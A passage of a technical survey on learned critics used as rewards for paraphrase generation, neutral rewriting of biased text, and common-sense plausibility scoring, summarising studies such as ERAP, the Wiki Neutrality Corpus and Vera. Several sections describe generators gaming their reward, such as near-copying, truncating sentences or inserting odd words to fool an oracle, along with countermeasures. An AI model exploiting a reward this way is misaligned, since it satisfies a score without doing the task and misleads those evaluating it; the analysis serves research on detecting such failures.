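
$$f=0.4\,(r_l-p_l)+0.4\,r_s+0.2\,r_d$$

The term *r_s* measures how close the paraphrase is in meaning to the source, and *r_d* is 1 minus its BLEU overlap with the source. *r_l* is the probability that the paraphrase has the requested relation to the source, according to an "oracle" that runs an inference classifier in both directions. The penalty *p_l* comes from an adversary described below.

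If *r_s* is below 0.3 or above 0.98, every term becomes zero. The lower limit removes the reward for sentences that have lost the source's meaning, and the upper limit removes it for copies.

In an invented example, the user asks for an equivalent sentence and the penalty is zero. Without the upper limit, an exact copy (*r_l* = 1, *r_s* = 1, *r_d* = 0) would earn 0.80, more than the 0.76 for a good paraphrase (*r_l* = 0.9, *r_s* = 0.75, *r_d* = 0.5). The limit cuts the copy's reward to zero, but a near-copy that changes one word (*r_l* = 1, *r_s* = 0.97, *r_d* = 0.15) might still earn 0.82. The limit therefore rules out exact copying but can leave the highest reward just inside it. In the experiments, ERAP's outputs were indeed less varied than those of the model it started from, with mostly conservative changes to words and syntax.

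The relation score also caused problems. Before reinforcement learning, the oracle found the requested relation in 65.5% of outputs. When Sancheti and colleagues rewarded this score alone, the figure rose to 96.8%, well above the 81.6% for human-written references. The generator had learned shortcuts. For example, when asked for a more general version of a sentence about a shirtless man escorting a horse that pulls a carriage, it wrote "a shirtless man escorts it."

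Adding the similarity score kept more of the content but encouraged copying, and adding the difference score reduced the copying. The oracle still detected the requested relation in 93.6% of outputs, partly because the generator had also learned to make sentences more specific by inserting irrelevant words, as in "a desert man" or "play outside with mexico".

The adversary targets these tricks. It is a classifier trained to predict the requested relation from the paraphrase alone. It should not be able to do this reliably for a genuine paraphrase, because the relation depends on both sentences. A habit such as adding "with mexico" makes the relation predictable, and the generator is then penalized. The adversary and the generator train alternately, so the adversary can learn to detect new tricks as they appear. With the adversary, the oracle's figure fell to 68.6%.

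Sancheti and colleagues also judged the relation themselves for 25 outputs from each system, without knowing which system had written them. They found the requested relation in 64% of ERAP's outputs, close to the oracle's figure, and in 48% of outputs from the model before reinforcement learning. But human similarity ratings fell from 4.67 to 3.95 out of 5.

The gap was much wider for a best-of-n system that generated 20 paraphrases without relation control and chose among them using a combined score that included the oracle's. The oracle found the requested relation in 66.9% of the selected outputs, but the human judges found it in only 7 of 25 (28%). Even with so few outputs, the 95% confidence interval for the human figure, about 14% to 48%, is entirely below the oracle's figure.

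## Judging whether a text is neutral

A paraphrase critic compares two sentences, but a neutrality critic usually scores one sentence by itself. Rewarding neutrality alone therefore favours omitting content, the opposite problem to copying, because a sentence with little content has little that a classifier could mark as biased.

### What "bias" classifiers measure

Researchers use the word "bias" for several different properties of a text. A guidebook that calls a museum's new wing "magnificent" has subjective wording but no political slant. A report on the minimum wage that lists only the costs can have a strong slant without any opinionated words. An insult aimed at an ethnic group is hostile, which is what toxicity classifiers try to detect. A reference letter that describes a student as "lovely" hints at the student's gender, and some researchers call that bias too. A classifier trained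 to detect one of these properties can miss the others.

Much of the research on neutrality relies on Wikipedia and its "neutral point of view" (NPOV) policy. The policy's main instructions, quoted in *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (2025), are to describe disputes without joining them, to prefer nonjudgmental language, and to include every verifiable view that carries enough weight. The policy covers both tone and the balance of viewpoints, but most quantitative research measures only tone, as *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) points out. A classifier that reads one sentence at a time cannot judge balance, so every sentence of the one-sided minimum-wage report could pass. *Recommended Practices* also warns against using sentiment analysis as a substitute, because a plain statement that someone has died can have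 negative sentiment and a neutral tone.

*Mitigating Political Bias in Language Models through Reinforced Calibration* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) used reinforcement learning to reduce the political slant of GPT-2, an early language model. The reward came from either word embeddings (vectors that represent word meanings) or a classifier. Bias fell by both the paper's own metrics and human evaluation.

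### How editors' changes become labels

The largest source of labels for subjective wording is the Wiki Neutrality Corpus. Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues built it from Wikipedia's edit history instead of hiring annotators, and described it in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (2019). They collected 423,823 revisions from 2004 to 2019 in which the editor gave neutrality as a reason for the change. They discarded revisions that touched more than one sentence, changed very little, changed more than half the words, fixed spelling or grammar, or added references. This left 181,496 pairs of sentences from before and after an edit.

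Each pair supplies labels for both sentences and words. In one pair, an editor changed "books revealing a vast world conspiracy" to "books alleging a vast world conspiracy". A sentence classifier learns to label the first version biased and the second neutral, while a word-level detector learns to label "revealing" biased and the words the editor kept unbiased. The corpus also has 385,639 unedited sentences that appeared next to edited ones, which serve as further examples of neutral text.

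Pryzant and colleagues sorted 500 random pairs by hand to see what kinds of bias the edits removed.

| Kind of edit | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing (wording that takes a side or praises) | 57.7% | "the deepest game" → "one of the deepest games" |
| Epistemological (wording that makes a claim more or less believable) | 25.0% | "revealing" → "alleging" |
| Demographic (assumptions about gender, race and so on) | 11.7% | "mankind" → "humanity" |
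| Noise (no bias involved) | 5.6% | "Battle of Bassorah" → "Battle of the Camel" |

The corpus also contains errors less visible than the 5.6%. An editor who fixes one biased word may leave others, which the corpus then labels as neutral. *Reinforced Sequence Training based Subjective Bias Correction* (Madanagopal and Caverlee, 2023) reports that where a sentence had several instances of bias, more than 15% of the corrected versions still contained some. The filters drop edits that added references or changed several sentences. This removes many of the cases in which the editor restored balance by adding a missing view, so a critic has fewer such examples to learn from.

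Each label also comes from one editor at one time, and that editor could see the whole article, while the classifier sees one sentence. Experienced editors supply most of the labels. People with less than a month on the site made 15% of the neutrality edits, compared with 34% of edits in general.

### Finding the biased word and replacing it

Pryzant and colleagues trained a detector that gives each word a probability of being biased. It combines BERT with features such as lists of hedging words and the topic of the article. They tested it on sentences in which an editor had changed exactly one word, and counted the detector as correct if it gave that word the highest probability. It was correct 75.9% of the time. BERT alone reached 74.4%, a bag-of-words model 58.4%, and crowdworkers 54.3%.

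These figures measure how well a detector locates the problem in a biased sentence, but not how often it would flag a neutral sentence or pass a biased one, which is what matters for a critic. The detector may have outperformed the crowdworkers because it detects subtle bias that untrained people overlook, or because it learned the habits of Wikipedia's editors from 50,000 examples that the crowdworkers never saw.

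Pryzant and colleagues then built two rewriting systems. The modular system uses the detector to tell the rewriter which words to change. If *h_i* is the rewriter's internal representation of word *i* and *p_i* the detector's probability, the system replaces it with

$$h_i' = h_i + p_i\,v$$

where *v* is a vector learned during training. The more biased a word seems, the more of *v* its representation contains, and the rewriter learns to treat *v* as a sign that the word should go. The concurrent system has no separate detector and learns to rewrite the sentence directly.

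Crowdworkers who had passed a five-question test compared each rewrite with its source, without knowing which was which. The bias score in the table runs from −2 to 2, and a negative score means the rewrite was less biased. A positive fluency score means the rewrite read better. The meaning score runs from 0 (identical) to 4 (totally different).

| Rewrite | Exact match with the editor | Bias | Fluency | Change in meaning |
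|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the word the detector picks | 38.2% | −0.32 | −0.25 | 1.11 |
| Modular system | 45.8% | −0.47 | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| Concurrent system | 44.9% | −0.42 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| Wikipedia editor | 100% | −0.55 | −0.08 | 1.13 |

Deleting one word gives the editor's exact sentence 38% of the time and reduces bias more than half as much as the editors' changes do. Deletion is often the right edit, so a critic can't treat every deletion as cheating. The editors' own changes altered the meaning about as much as deletion did, as expected, since taking out "magnificent" removes the writer's praise. But the raters agreed only moderately on bias (Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was 0.51) and weakly on meaning (0.33), so small differences in the last column mean little.

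Exact matches understate the systems' performance. Pryzant and colleagues examined 50 errors and found that 42% were rewrites that differed from the editor's. Four-fifths of those had still neutralised the sentence. Other rewrites went wrong in ways that a neutrality score would not detect. The modular system changed the opening of one sentence from a partisan text from "Activists have filed a lawsuit" to "Critics of it have filed a lawsuit".

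### Neutral rewriting guided by gradients

He, Majumder and McAuley (2021), in *Detect and Perturb*, define neutrality as the absence of cues to a sensitive attribute. Their main dataset consists of reference letters for applicants to a graduate programme, and the aim is to rewrite each sentence so that a classifier cannot tell the applicant's gender or nationality. The method has two stages:

1. A BERT classifier learns to predict the attribute from a sentence. The system masks the words that receive the most attention from the classifier. He and colleagues tried masking the top 10%, 20% and 30%, and found that the choice made little difference.
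2. A second model, BART, fills in the sentence from the words that remain. As it writes, the system adjusts its hidden states by gradient descent, as PPLM does, to lower a neutrality loss.

For a sentence *x̃* and a set *C* of possible attribute values, the loss is

$$L_{\text{neutral}}=-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{a\in C}\log p(a\mid\tilde{x})$$

With two genders, a sentence that the classifier rates 90% likely to describe a woman has a loss of 1.20. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the classifier gives each gender a probability of 50%. PPLM usually pushes text toward an attribute, but this loss pushes it toward the point where the classifier is most uncertain.

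The formula does not include the source sentence, so text with no information about the applicant can reach the minimum as well as a careful rewrite can. The results for gender show that this happens. BLEU, here on a scale from 0 to 1, measures how much of the source's wording remains. The last column gives the accuracy of a second classifier that predicts from the text whether the university admitted the applicant. He and colleagues use this accuracy to check that the text keeps useful information.

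| System | Gender classifier's accuracy | BLEU with the source | Admission classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original letters | 92.5% | 1.00 | 63.2% |
| Masking and refilling only | 75.5% | 0.44 | 61.7% |
| Gradient guidance only | 50.0% | 0.08 | 58.7% |
| Both stages | 51.6% | 0.64 | 63.0% |

Guidance without masking gave the best neutrality score and the worst text. In one letter, the writer said that a student's course "made this lovely girl really popular in classroom". The output was nonsense, beginning "A class almost one third time I got on the topic". The full system changed "lovely girl" to "young student" and kept the point of the sentence. He and colleagues attribute the loss of content without masking partly to the base model, an ordinary BART that they had not trained to refill masked sentences, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of masking.

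The admission classifier's score is a weak check on whether a rewrite kept useful information. In the nationality experiment, text from guidance alone had a BLEU of 0.07, yet the classifier scored 62.5% on this nearly meaningless text, close to the 64.9% it scored on the full system's output. The full system also reduced the nationality classifier's accuracy only to 52.4%, whereas random guessing among the four groups would be right 25% of the time.

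In at least one case, the full system also removed a pronoun without making the letter any better. It began a sentence about an applicant's "desire for perfection" with the gendered word "Her", then extended it into an invented name, "Heragur's". He et al. report no formal human evaluation, only that manual inspection suggested the automatic scores reflect how people perceive neutrality. They recommend that someone check the outputs before use.

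### A neutrality classifier as the reward

Madanagopal and Caverlee trained rewriters by policy gradient, using a neutrality critic together with two other classifiers. For a source *x* and a rewrite *ŷ*, the reward is

$$R(x,\hat{y})=\alpha R_N(\hat{y})+\beta R_S(x,\hat{y})+\gamma R_F(\hat{y})$$

*R_N* is the critic's probability that the rewrite is neutral. *R_S* measures how similar the rewrite is in meaning to the source. It uses a model trained on pairs of biased and neutral Wikipedia sentences so that a change of tone alone does not lower the score. *R_F* is a classifier's estimate of whether the rewrite is grammatical.

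Madanagopal and Caverlee acknowledge that the first term alone could reward a partial sentence from which the model has cut everything biased. Only *R_S* opposes this, so the protection depends on its weight. Suppose the source is "Brave firefighters rescued two children from the terrifying blaze". These invented scores show how the balance can tip:

| Rewrite | Neutrality | Similarity | Fluency | Reward, equal weights | Reward, similarity weighted double |
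|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters rescued two children from a fire | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.907 | 0.910 |
| Firefighters rescued two children | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.910 | 0.883 |

With equal weights, the version that omits the fire earns slightly more.

Madanagopal and Caverlee trained versions with different rewards to see what each term contributed. They also compared a critic trained only on Wikipedia with one trained on additional sources, including partisan books and magazines. The similarity measure in the table is BERTScore, on which an unchanged copy of the source scores 100.

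| Reward | BART: neutrality | BART: similarity | Smaller model: neutrality | Smaller model: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 52.5 | 83.2 | 45.1 | 86.1 |
| Wikipedia critic | 61.2 | 84.5 | 59.1 | 87.7 |
| Broader critic | 66.5 | 82.2 | 63.7 | 85.2 |
| Broader critic, similarity and fluency | 66.5 | 94.7 | 63.7 | 93.0 |

Training on the broader critic alone lowered similarity by about one point in both models, so the table shows no sign that the models were deleting large parts of the text. Adding the other two rewards raised similarity by 8 to 12 points and left neutrality almost unchanged. These automatic scores are reasonable evidence that the combined reward is better, although nobody rated the intermediate versions by hand.

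The neutrality scores are less trustworthy because they appear to come from the same classifier that supplied the reward. The paper credits both the reward classifier and the scoring classifier, each cross-domain with 89% accuracy, to the same earlier work. A rise in these scores shows that training increased the reward, but does not show that the text became more neutral.

Ten judges with a background in computational linguistics also rated 100 sentences and saw an improvement. On a scale from −2 to 2, where lower is less biased, the smaller model's rating fell from −0.22 to −0.48 after training with the full reward. BART's rating fell only from −0.42 to −0.49, although its critic score had risen by 14 points. The judges agreed well on neutrality, with a kappa of 0.72.

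Their ratings do not settle whether the rewriters deleted content, because the paper defines a score of 4 as very similar content but treats lower scores as better in its results. The comparison with older systems also has a problem. The paper gives neutrality scores of 38.19 for word deletion and 45.80 for Pryzant and colleagues' system, but Pryzant and colleagues reported those same figures as exact-match rates, which measure something else.

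Some of the sample outputs lose or change information. BART rewrote "They promote the false perception that evolution is a theory in crisis" as "They promote the perception that evolution is in crisis among minorities." In another example, "one of the only places" to get an authentic egg cream became "the restaurant is famous" for it, which is no more neutral than the original.

### Language models compared with Wikipedia's editors

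Instead of training a classifier, a developer could give a language model Wikipedia's neutrality policy. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium, all since superseded. Each model classified sentences from the Wiki Neutrality Corpus as biased or neutral, with equal numbers of each. Overall, the models were right 58% of the time, and the best combination of model and prompt reached 63%. Since chance agreement is 50%, these accuracies correspond to kappas of only 0.16 and 0.26.

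Including the policy in the prompt made no significant difference. The models also erred in different directions. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 called 83% of the sentences biased, while Mistral-Medium tended to call them neutral. If one developer had used ChatGPT 3.5 as a critic and another had used Mistral-Medium, they would have trained their generators toward different standards from the same written policy.

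Many false alarms came from a single loaded word. One sentence reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite, and GPT-4 flagged it for stating an opinion as fact, although the sentence attributed the opinion to the advertisement. Label noise explains little of the poor result. When Ashkinaze and colleagues simulated the corpus's 5.6% error rate, average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Missing context may explain more, since an editor may have changed a sentence because of something elsewhere in the article.

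GPT-4 did better at rewriting sentences that an editor had already flagged. It removed 79% of the words that the editors removed, but only 37% of its removals matched theirs. It changed about 14 words per sentence, compared with fewer than 4 for the editors, and it added more words than it cut, whereas the editors mostly cut. Telling it to change only what was necessary reduced these differences but did not eliminate them.

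Ashkinaze and colleagues then showed pairs of rewrites to 147 crowdworkers, who chose GPT-4's version as more neutral about 70% of the time. They also chose it as more fluent 65% or 57% of the time, depending on the prompt, so better grammar may have influenced their judgments of neutrality. The editors also sometimes chose less neutral wording than GPT-4. Where an article claimed that a clinic offering herbal medicine "can treat" many conditions, the editor wrote "treats", which sounds even more certain, while one of GPT-4's versions had "claims to treat".

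The choice of judges therefore determines what a generator learns. A critic trained on the crowdworkers' preferences would reward extensive rewriting, most of which a critic trained on the editors' changes would penalise.

Newer tools are language models fine-tuned for the task. Radwan, ElKady and colleagues (2026) released two in *UnBias-Plus* that mark biased phrases, explain the problem and suggest a replacement. On 350 news samples, half of them biased, the larger model removed about 61% of the bias and the smaller one 58%. The larger model was better at leaving unbiased text alone, but the smaller one caught more of the biased words (85% against 71%). On average, the rewrites were almost exactly as long as the originals, which is a simple and useful check that the models weren't removing bias by deleting text. However, a language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated the bias, and the paper reports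 no human ratings.

Wikipedia now uses a neutrality model to advise human writers. Its Tone Check feature is meant to prompt new contributors to reword promotional language before an experienced volunteer reverts it. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, the project tracker of Wikipedia's developers, 56% of new-content edits by newcomers and junior contributors included at least one "peacock" word, the site's term for puffery. This figure counts words from a list, so it does not measure how often edits violate policy. The developers invited volunteers to review the model, and a later Phabricator entry marks as complete both a controlled trial and the feature's release as a default on partner wikis.

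### Whose judgement the critic learns

A classifier trained on people's labels also learns their misreadings. Sap and colleagues showed this for toxicity in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019). Annotators were more likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive, and classifiers trained on those labels repeated the error. Telling annotators a tweet's likely dialect made them less likely to call it offensive, so the original labels had reflected unfamiliarity with the dialect as well as hostility.

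A generator trained on a critic's scores can learn this error. He and colleagues quote "She gone dance without da bands lol" as a tweet whose wording reveals the writer's race. The tweet is not hostile, but if a toxicity critic scores such sentences as worse than their standard English equivalents, training will teach the generator to avoid the dialect.

Strong optimisation makes disagreement between people and classifiers more visible. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl et al., 2021) found that human raters often disagreed with the classifier's high toxicity scores for text from strongly detoxified models. Detoxification also made the models worse at modelling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects.

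Part of the disagreement arises because precision depends on the generator as well as the classifier. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 5% of harmless ones. If 200 of a model's 1,000 outputs are toxic, about 82% of the flagged texts are toxic. If detoxification leaves only 10 toxic outputs, precision drops to about 15%, and training to lower the score then mostly penalizes harmless text. In practice, the classifier's error rates would probably rise too, because the toxic texts that survive training are likely to be ones it misses.

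### Does neutrality have a correct answer?

Some judgements of neutrality are arguably right or wrong. "Exposed as unprincipled" presupposes that the person is unprincipled and "described as unprincipled" does not, whatever any community thinks. Whether a sentence attributes an opinion to someone is also a matter of fact, so GPT-4's objection to the Obama example was a mistake. Pryzant and colleagues add that a presupposition is not subjective if it is true, so a better system would check facts as well as wording. On this view, more data and better models should reduce a critic's errors.

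The opposing view is that neutrality is whatever a community settles on through argument. Ashkinaze and colleagues cite a scholar of Wikipedia who describes neutrality there as a process more than an end result. They also cite a history of the article on clean coal technology, whose editors rewrote 39 facts 142 times over three years. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* describes NPOV classifiers as a good fit for Wikipedia's own articles but warns against using them to compare Wikipedia with other sources without further evaluation, since the differences they find may be stylistic. Radwan and colleagues present their own tool as an aid to human reviewers because different communities can read the same phrase differently.

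People who learn the same rule for judging neutrality will apply it alike whether the rule describes a fact or a convention, so high agreement between raters does not show which it describes. Madanagopal and Caverlee's judges agreed well on neutrality, but they had similar training and had read the same definition with worked examples.

The two views fit different parts of the data. Epistemological edits, a quarter of Pryzant and colleagues' sample, often turn on what a sentence presupposes, and a critic can be straightforwardly wrong about these. Framing edits are more than twice as common, and many of them depend on how much praise or blame an encyclopedia should allow. For those, a critic can at best predict what a particular group would decide. Ashkinaze and colleagues say that a panel of Wikipedia editors would be the ideal baseline, though hard to recruit. Without knowing how often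 such editors agree, we can't tell whether a detector that picks the same word as the editor 76% of the time is close to the best possible accuracy or far below it.

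## Judging whether a statement is plausible to common sense

A common-sense critic scores statements about everyday life. Many of these, such as "a marble floats in mercury," have a definite answer, whereas whether an encyclopedia should call a museum wing "magnificent" is open to argument. A fact-checking system searches documents for evidence, but few documents mention that a house weighs more than a pound, so the critic looks nothing up and relies on what it learned in training.

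*VERA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a critic for common-sense statements in general. Vera takes one self-contained declarative sentence and returns a plausibility score between 0 and 1. In February 2023, ChatGPT reportedly wrote that a marble would sink to the bottom of a bowl of mercury because it is much less dense than mercury. Vera gives that claim 0.04 and a corrected version, in which the marble floats, 0.96.

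### Plausible, true and probable

Some true statements are not common sense. Liu, Wang and colleagues exclude "Ljubljana is the capital of Slovenia" from Vera's scope because it is encyclopedic knowledge. A statement can also be reasonable without being strictly true. "Birds can fly" is a generic, a general claim that allows exceptions such as penguins. "X starts running, so X gets in shape", from the machine-written collection of West and colleagues, describes a likely but not certain result of running.

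The probability that a language model will write a sentence is also different from the sentence's plausibility. People rarely state the obvious, so how often a phrase appears in text is a poor guide to how common the thing it describes is. *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of black sheep, which are rare, although "black sheep" is an idiom. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overestimated how likely a sheep is to be black.

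Liu, Wang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 in two ways on the same multiple-choice questions. It got 66.0% right when they ranked the answers by the probability it assigned to each answer's text, and 76.3% when they asked it whether each statement was correct.

### How Vera learned to score statements

Vera learned from about 7 million statements. Over 6 million came from two knowledge bases, which are large collections of everyday facts, and about 400,000 came from 19 sets of questions. Almost none of this material arrived as labelled true and false statements, so Liu, Wang and colleagues converted it automatically:

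1. For a multiple-choice question, a program joins the question to each answer. This makes a group of similar statements, one correct and the others incorrect. A yes-or-no question gives a single statement.
2. For a fact from a knowledge base, a program replaces the subject with three random ones to make three falsehoods.
3. For nine of the question sets, a small language model writes 50 more answers to each question. The three it considers least likely become extra falsehoods, provided that their probability is below 0.15.

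The second and third steps can produce wrong labels. If a program changes "Pianos have keys" to "Maps have keys", it will label a true statement false. The third step also treats improbable text as false, which is risky because people seldom write down obvious truths. Liu, Wang and colleagues chose the 0.15 limit after inspecting a few examples by hand, and they acknowledge that the knowledge-base statements are noisier. They therefore trained Vera on those statements first and then on the question sets, which worked better than mixing the two.

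The model is the encoder of T5, a pretrained language model, with about 5 billion parameters in this part. It turns a statement into a vector **h**, then into a single number *z*, and then into the score *s* = σ(*z*). Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

$$L=L_{\text{bin}}+L_{\text{mc}}+0.1\,L_{\text{ctr}}$$

The binary loss is the usual cross-entropy between score and label. The multi-class loss compares the correct statement's number, *z*_\*, with those of all the statements in its group:

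$$L_{\text{mc}}=-\log\frac{e^{z_*}}{\sum_{c}e^{z_c}}$$

Suppose the correct statement has *z* = 2 and the two wrong ones have 1 and −1. The multi-class loss is then 0.35. Adding 3 to all three values leaves this loss unchanged, but the wrong statements now score 0.98 and 0.88. Only the binary loss penalises these high scores, so a critic that must accept or reject one statement at a time needs the binary loss.

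The contrastive loss works on the vectors. For statement *i*, let *P* be the other statements in the batch with the same label and *N* those with the opposite label:

$$L_{\text{ctr}}=-\log\frac{\sum_{k\in P}e^{\cos(\mathbf{h}_i,\mathbf{h}_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{k\in P\cup N}e^{\cos(\mathbf{h}_i,\mathbf{h}_k)/\tau}}$$

The loss falls as the vectors of statements with the same label move closer together and those with opposite labels move apart. The temperature τ, set to 0.05, makes the loss sensitive to small differences in similarity. When Liu, Wang and colleagues removed this loss, accuracy fell mostly on benchmarks that Vera had not trained on. The machine-written falsehoods also helped most on those benchmarks, but they slightly lowered accuracy on the ones Vera had trained on.

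The trained model was overconfident, so the last step is temperature scaling, which divides *z* by a constant *T* before computing the score. With *T* = 2, for example, a statement with *z* = 3 scores 0.82 instead of 0.95. Liu, Wang and colleagues chose the *T* that gave the lowest calibration error on validation data. Dividing by a positive constant doesn't change the order of the scores or which of them exceed 0.5, so accuracy stays the same.

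### What Vera's accuracy measures

Vera reached an average accuracy of 85.5% on 17 benchmarks whose training questions it had seen. On five new benchmarks with similar tasks it reached 81.7%, and on seven with less familiar tasks, 83.4%. The best of the other models, Flan-T5, reached 79.5%, 77.6% and 78.9% on the same three groups, even though it had trained on some of the benchmarks that were new to Vera.

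Twenty-five of the 29 benchmarks are multiple-choice, where Vera only has to score the right answer above the others. A critic that checks a single draft has no other answers to compare it with. The remaining four benchmarks are closer to a critic's work, because each item is one statement to accept or reject:

| Benchmark | Vera | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 68.6% | 81.0% |
| Spatial Commonsense | 93.4% | 100.0% |
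| StrategyQA | 65.1% | 70.0% |
| CREAK | 85.2% | 91.0% |

GPT-4 did better on all four, although Vera was far ahead on the familiar multiple-choice questions (86.6% against 71.8%). The scoring method may explain the contrast. GPT-4 returned only "yes" or "no", so when it said "yes" to several answers, random noise broke the tie. Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate its ability. GPT-4's figures are all whole percentages, which suggests small samples, so the gaps of five or six points could be chance, though the gap on CommonsenseQA 2.0 is less likely to be.

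Vera's calibration error was at most 3% on these benchmarks and at most 8% on machine-written statements. The result for the unfamiliar benchmarks is stronger evidence because Liu, Wang and colleagues used the familiar ones to choose *T*.

Vera's developers also collected 27 common-sense mistakes by ChatGPT that people had posted online, and wrote a corrected version of each. Vera flagged 20 of the 27 mistakes and wrongly flagged two of the corrections, which gives 91% precision and 74% recall. Its false-acceptance rate was 26%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 45%. The high precision depends on half of the statements being wrong. If only one in twenty were wrong, the same error rates would give a precision of about 34%.

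Vera gave a score of 0.86 to the false claim that a lunar eclipse can come the day after a solar one. A solar eclipse needs a new moon, and a lunar eclipse needs a full moon. The opposite claim, that this is impossible, scored 0.48. Because the two claims contradict each other, their scores should add up to about 1, but they add up to 1.34. Vera also accepted the false claim that one can draw a diagonal in a triangle (0.80) and rejected its denial (0.28). Liu, Wang and colleagues say that Vera is not very robust to paraphrase and negation. This is a serious weakness in a critic, since a generator can change a false claim's score by rewording it.

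Vera's judgements were still useful for filtering generated statements. In one experiment, GPT-3 wrote background statements to help a smaller model answer questions. The smaller model answered 60.5% of the questions correctly without the statements, 67.4% with all of them, and 70.7% with only those that Vera scored above 0.5. Accuracy was measured against known answers rather than Vera's own scores.

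### Critics that filter one generator

Earlier common-sense critics were built only to remove bad statements from one generator's output. West and colleagues built theirs for symbolic knowledge distillation, in which a large model generates knowledge as text and a smaller model trains on it. GPT-3 generated 6.5 million inferences about everyday events, and the critic discarded the lowest-scoring ones.

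Stricter filtering left fewer statements but raised the share that human raters accepted. The acceptance figures also give estimates of how many good and bad statements each setting kept:

| Statements kept | Accepted by human raters | Good statements kept | Bad statements kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 million (no filter) | 78.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 5.1 million | 88.4% | 88% | 42% |
| 4.4 million | 91.5% | 79% | 27% |
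| 3.0 million | 95.3% | 56% | 10% |
| 2.5 million | 96.4% | 47% | 6% |

At the strictest setting, the critic discarded more than half of the acceptable statements, and about two-thirds of everything it discarded was acceptable. This loss is tolerable when a generator can easily write more statements, but it would be a problem for a system that had to answer each question. West and colleagues note that their critic may reject every inference for some events.

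The smaller models benefited from stricter filtering. Human raters accepted 78.4% of the inferences from a model trained on the unfiltered statements and 87.5% from one trained on the 2.5 million filtered statements. They accepted 81.5% from a model trained on human-written statements. Filtering also made the collection less repetitive, raising the share of distinct statements from 68% to 80%.

However, the best threshold depends on the use. *CAR* (2023) describes question-answering models trained on the same GPT-3 statements, with several thresholds for the critic's score. Its reported results use a threshold of 0.7 for the RoBERTa base model and 0.0 for DeBERTa. A threshold of 0.0 apparently means no filtering.

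West and colleagues also examined what their critic had learned. Some bad statements fail because the inference does not fit the event, as when someone cannot find his shirt and is therefore wearing a shirt. Others contain an odd phrase, such as "has a fire in the bath", that a critic can detect without comparing the two parts. On average precision, which is high when good statements rank above bad ones, the full critic scored 94.0, a version that could not relate the event to the inference scored 87.1, and a random ranking scored 79.3. Roughly half of the critic's advantage over chance therefore came from judging the parts separately.

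Bhagavatula, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *I2D2*, used a critic to improve a much weaker generator, GPT-2 XL. The method, also called I2D2, produces generics such as "A board game should have at least two players" in four steps:

1. A program builds 1.6 million openings, such as "A bicycle has".
2. GPT-2 writes ten completions for each, under rules that keep them short and simple.
3. A critic trained on about 12,000 human labels filters the resulting 16 million statements and discards most of them.
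4. GPT-2 trains on the statements that passed, and the process repeats.

People judged 45% of GPT-2's statements true in the first version, 58% in the second and 62% in the third. They judged the statements before any filtering, so the generator itself had improved, not just its scores from the critic. Bhagavatula and colleagues ran only two rounds of this training and expected further rounds to help less.

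Raters judged over 90% of GPT-2's statements valid after the critic filtered them, compared with 62% without filtering. GPT-3, which is about 100 times larger, reached 82% without a critic. GPT-2's lead over GPT-3 is therefore due to the critic.

In *NovaCOMET*, West, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) moved to a freer format with a situation, a question about it and an answer. They collected 20,000 labels on a four-level scale: always or often true, sometimes true or likely, far-fetched or never true, and invalid. The top two levels count as plausible, so a statement that is only sometimes true can pass.

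One of their generators trained only on statements that the critic gave at least a 0.99 probability of being plausible. More than half of the data met that threshold. Another trained on all the statements, with the critic's rating of each included in the input, so users could later request statements of the kind the critic rates as plausible. This avoids discarding good statements, but the generator still learns the critic's standard for plausibility, including its errors.

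### Poor transfer to other material

Liu, Wang and colleagues tested the critics from symbolic knowledge distillation and I2D2 on Vera's 17 familiar benchmarks. The first averaged 36.6%, barely above the 34.5% expected from random guesses, and the second averaged 55.0%. Both critics had effectively filtered the output of the generators they were built for, so success at filtering one model's output is weak evidence of common-sense judgement in general.

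Classifiers generally do worse outside their training data, but format explains part of the failure here. The first critic was trained on pairs of sentences such as "Arnold doesn't like to wait. Because Arnold wanted to get the job done." The benchmarks include school science questions, which have a very different format. The I2D2 critic was trained on short general statements, and it was right 88% of the time when choosing the more sensible of two short sentences. On the single statements of CommonsenseQA 2.0, it was right only 44% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

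Vera beat the I2D2 critic by two percentage points of AUROC even on that critic's own material. Vera had trained on the same labels plus other data, but it is also about 14 times larger, so the comparison does not separate the effect of broader training from that of size.

### Later methods

A critic can give the right score for the wrong reason. It might reject "Mr. July ordered wires for dinner at a Chinese restaurant" because the name is odd, not because nobody eats wires. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Samples Constructing and Training for Commonsense Statements Estimation*, try to prevent this with altered copies of the training statements. Their program finds the words that contribute most to the critic's decision and replaces them with related words. It labels the result a counterexample, because changing "swim" to "run" can make a true statement false. They report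 a 3.07% improvement over earlier methods across nine datasets. Some of these labels may be wrong, though, because a true statement often stays true when a word is replaced with a related one, as when "cats" becomes "dogs" in "Cats have fur."

ComPaSS, the method of Cui and colleagues, scores plausibility without plausibility labels by comparing a sentence with a version that adds a detail, such as "There is a penguin" and "There is a black penguin". An existing model turns both sentences into vectors, and the similarity between the vectors is the plausibility score. Being black is already part of the usual idea of a penguin, so adding "black" barely changes the meaning, whereas adding "green" changes it a lot.

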